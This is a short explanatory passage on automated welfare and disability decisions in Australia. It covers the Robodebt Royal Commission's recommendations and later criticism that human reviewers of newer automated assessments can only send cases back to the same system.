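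The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems.

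Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible for disability support, rejected a comparison between automated disability support assessments and Robodebt because staff could still change a person's plan by hand, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says newer assessments lack that safeguard. Claimants can appeal to a human reviewer, even at the tribunal, but the reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then makes the decision again. A tribunal member who found that the system had averaged a claimant's income would therefore have to return the case to the same system.
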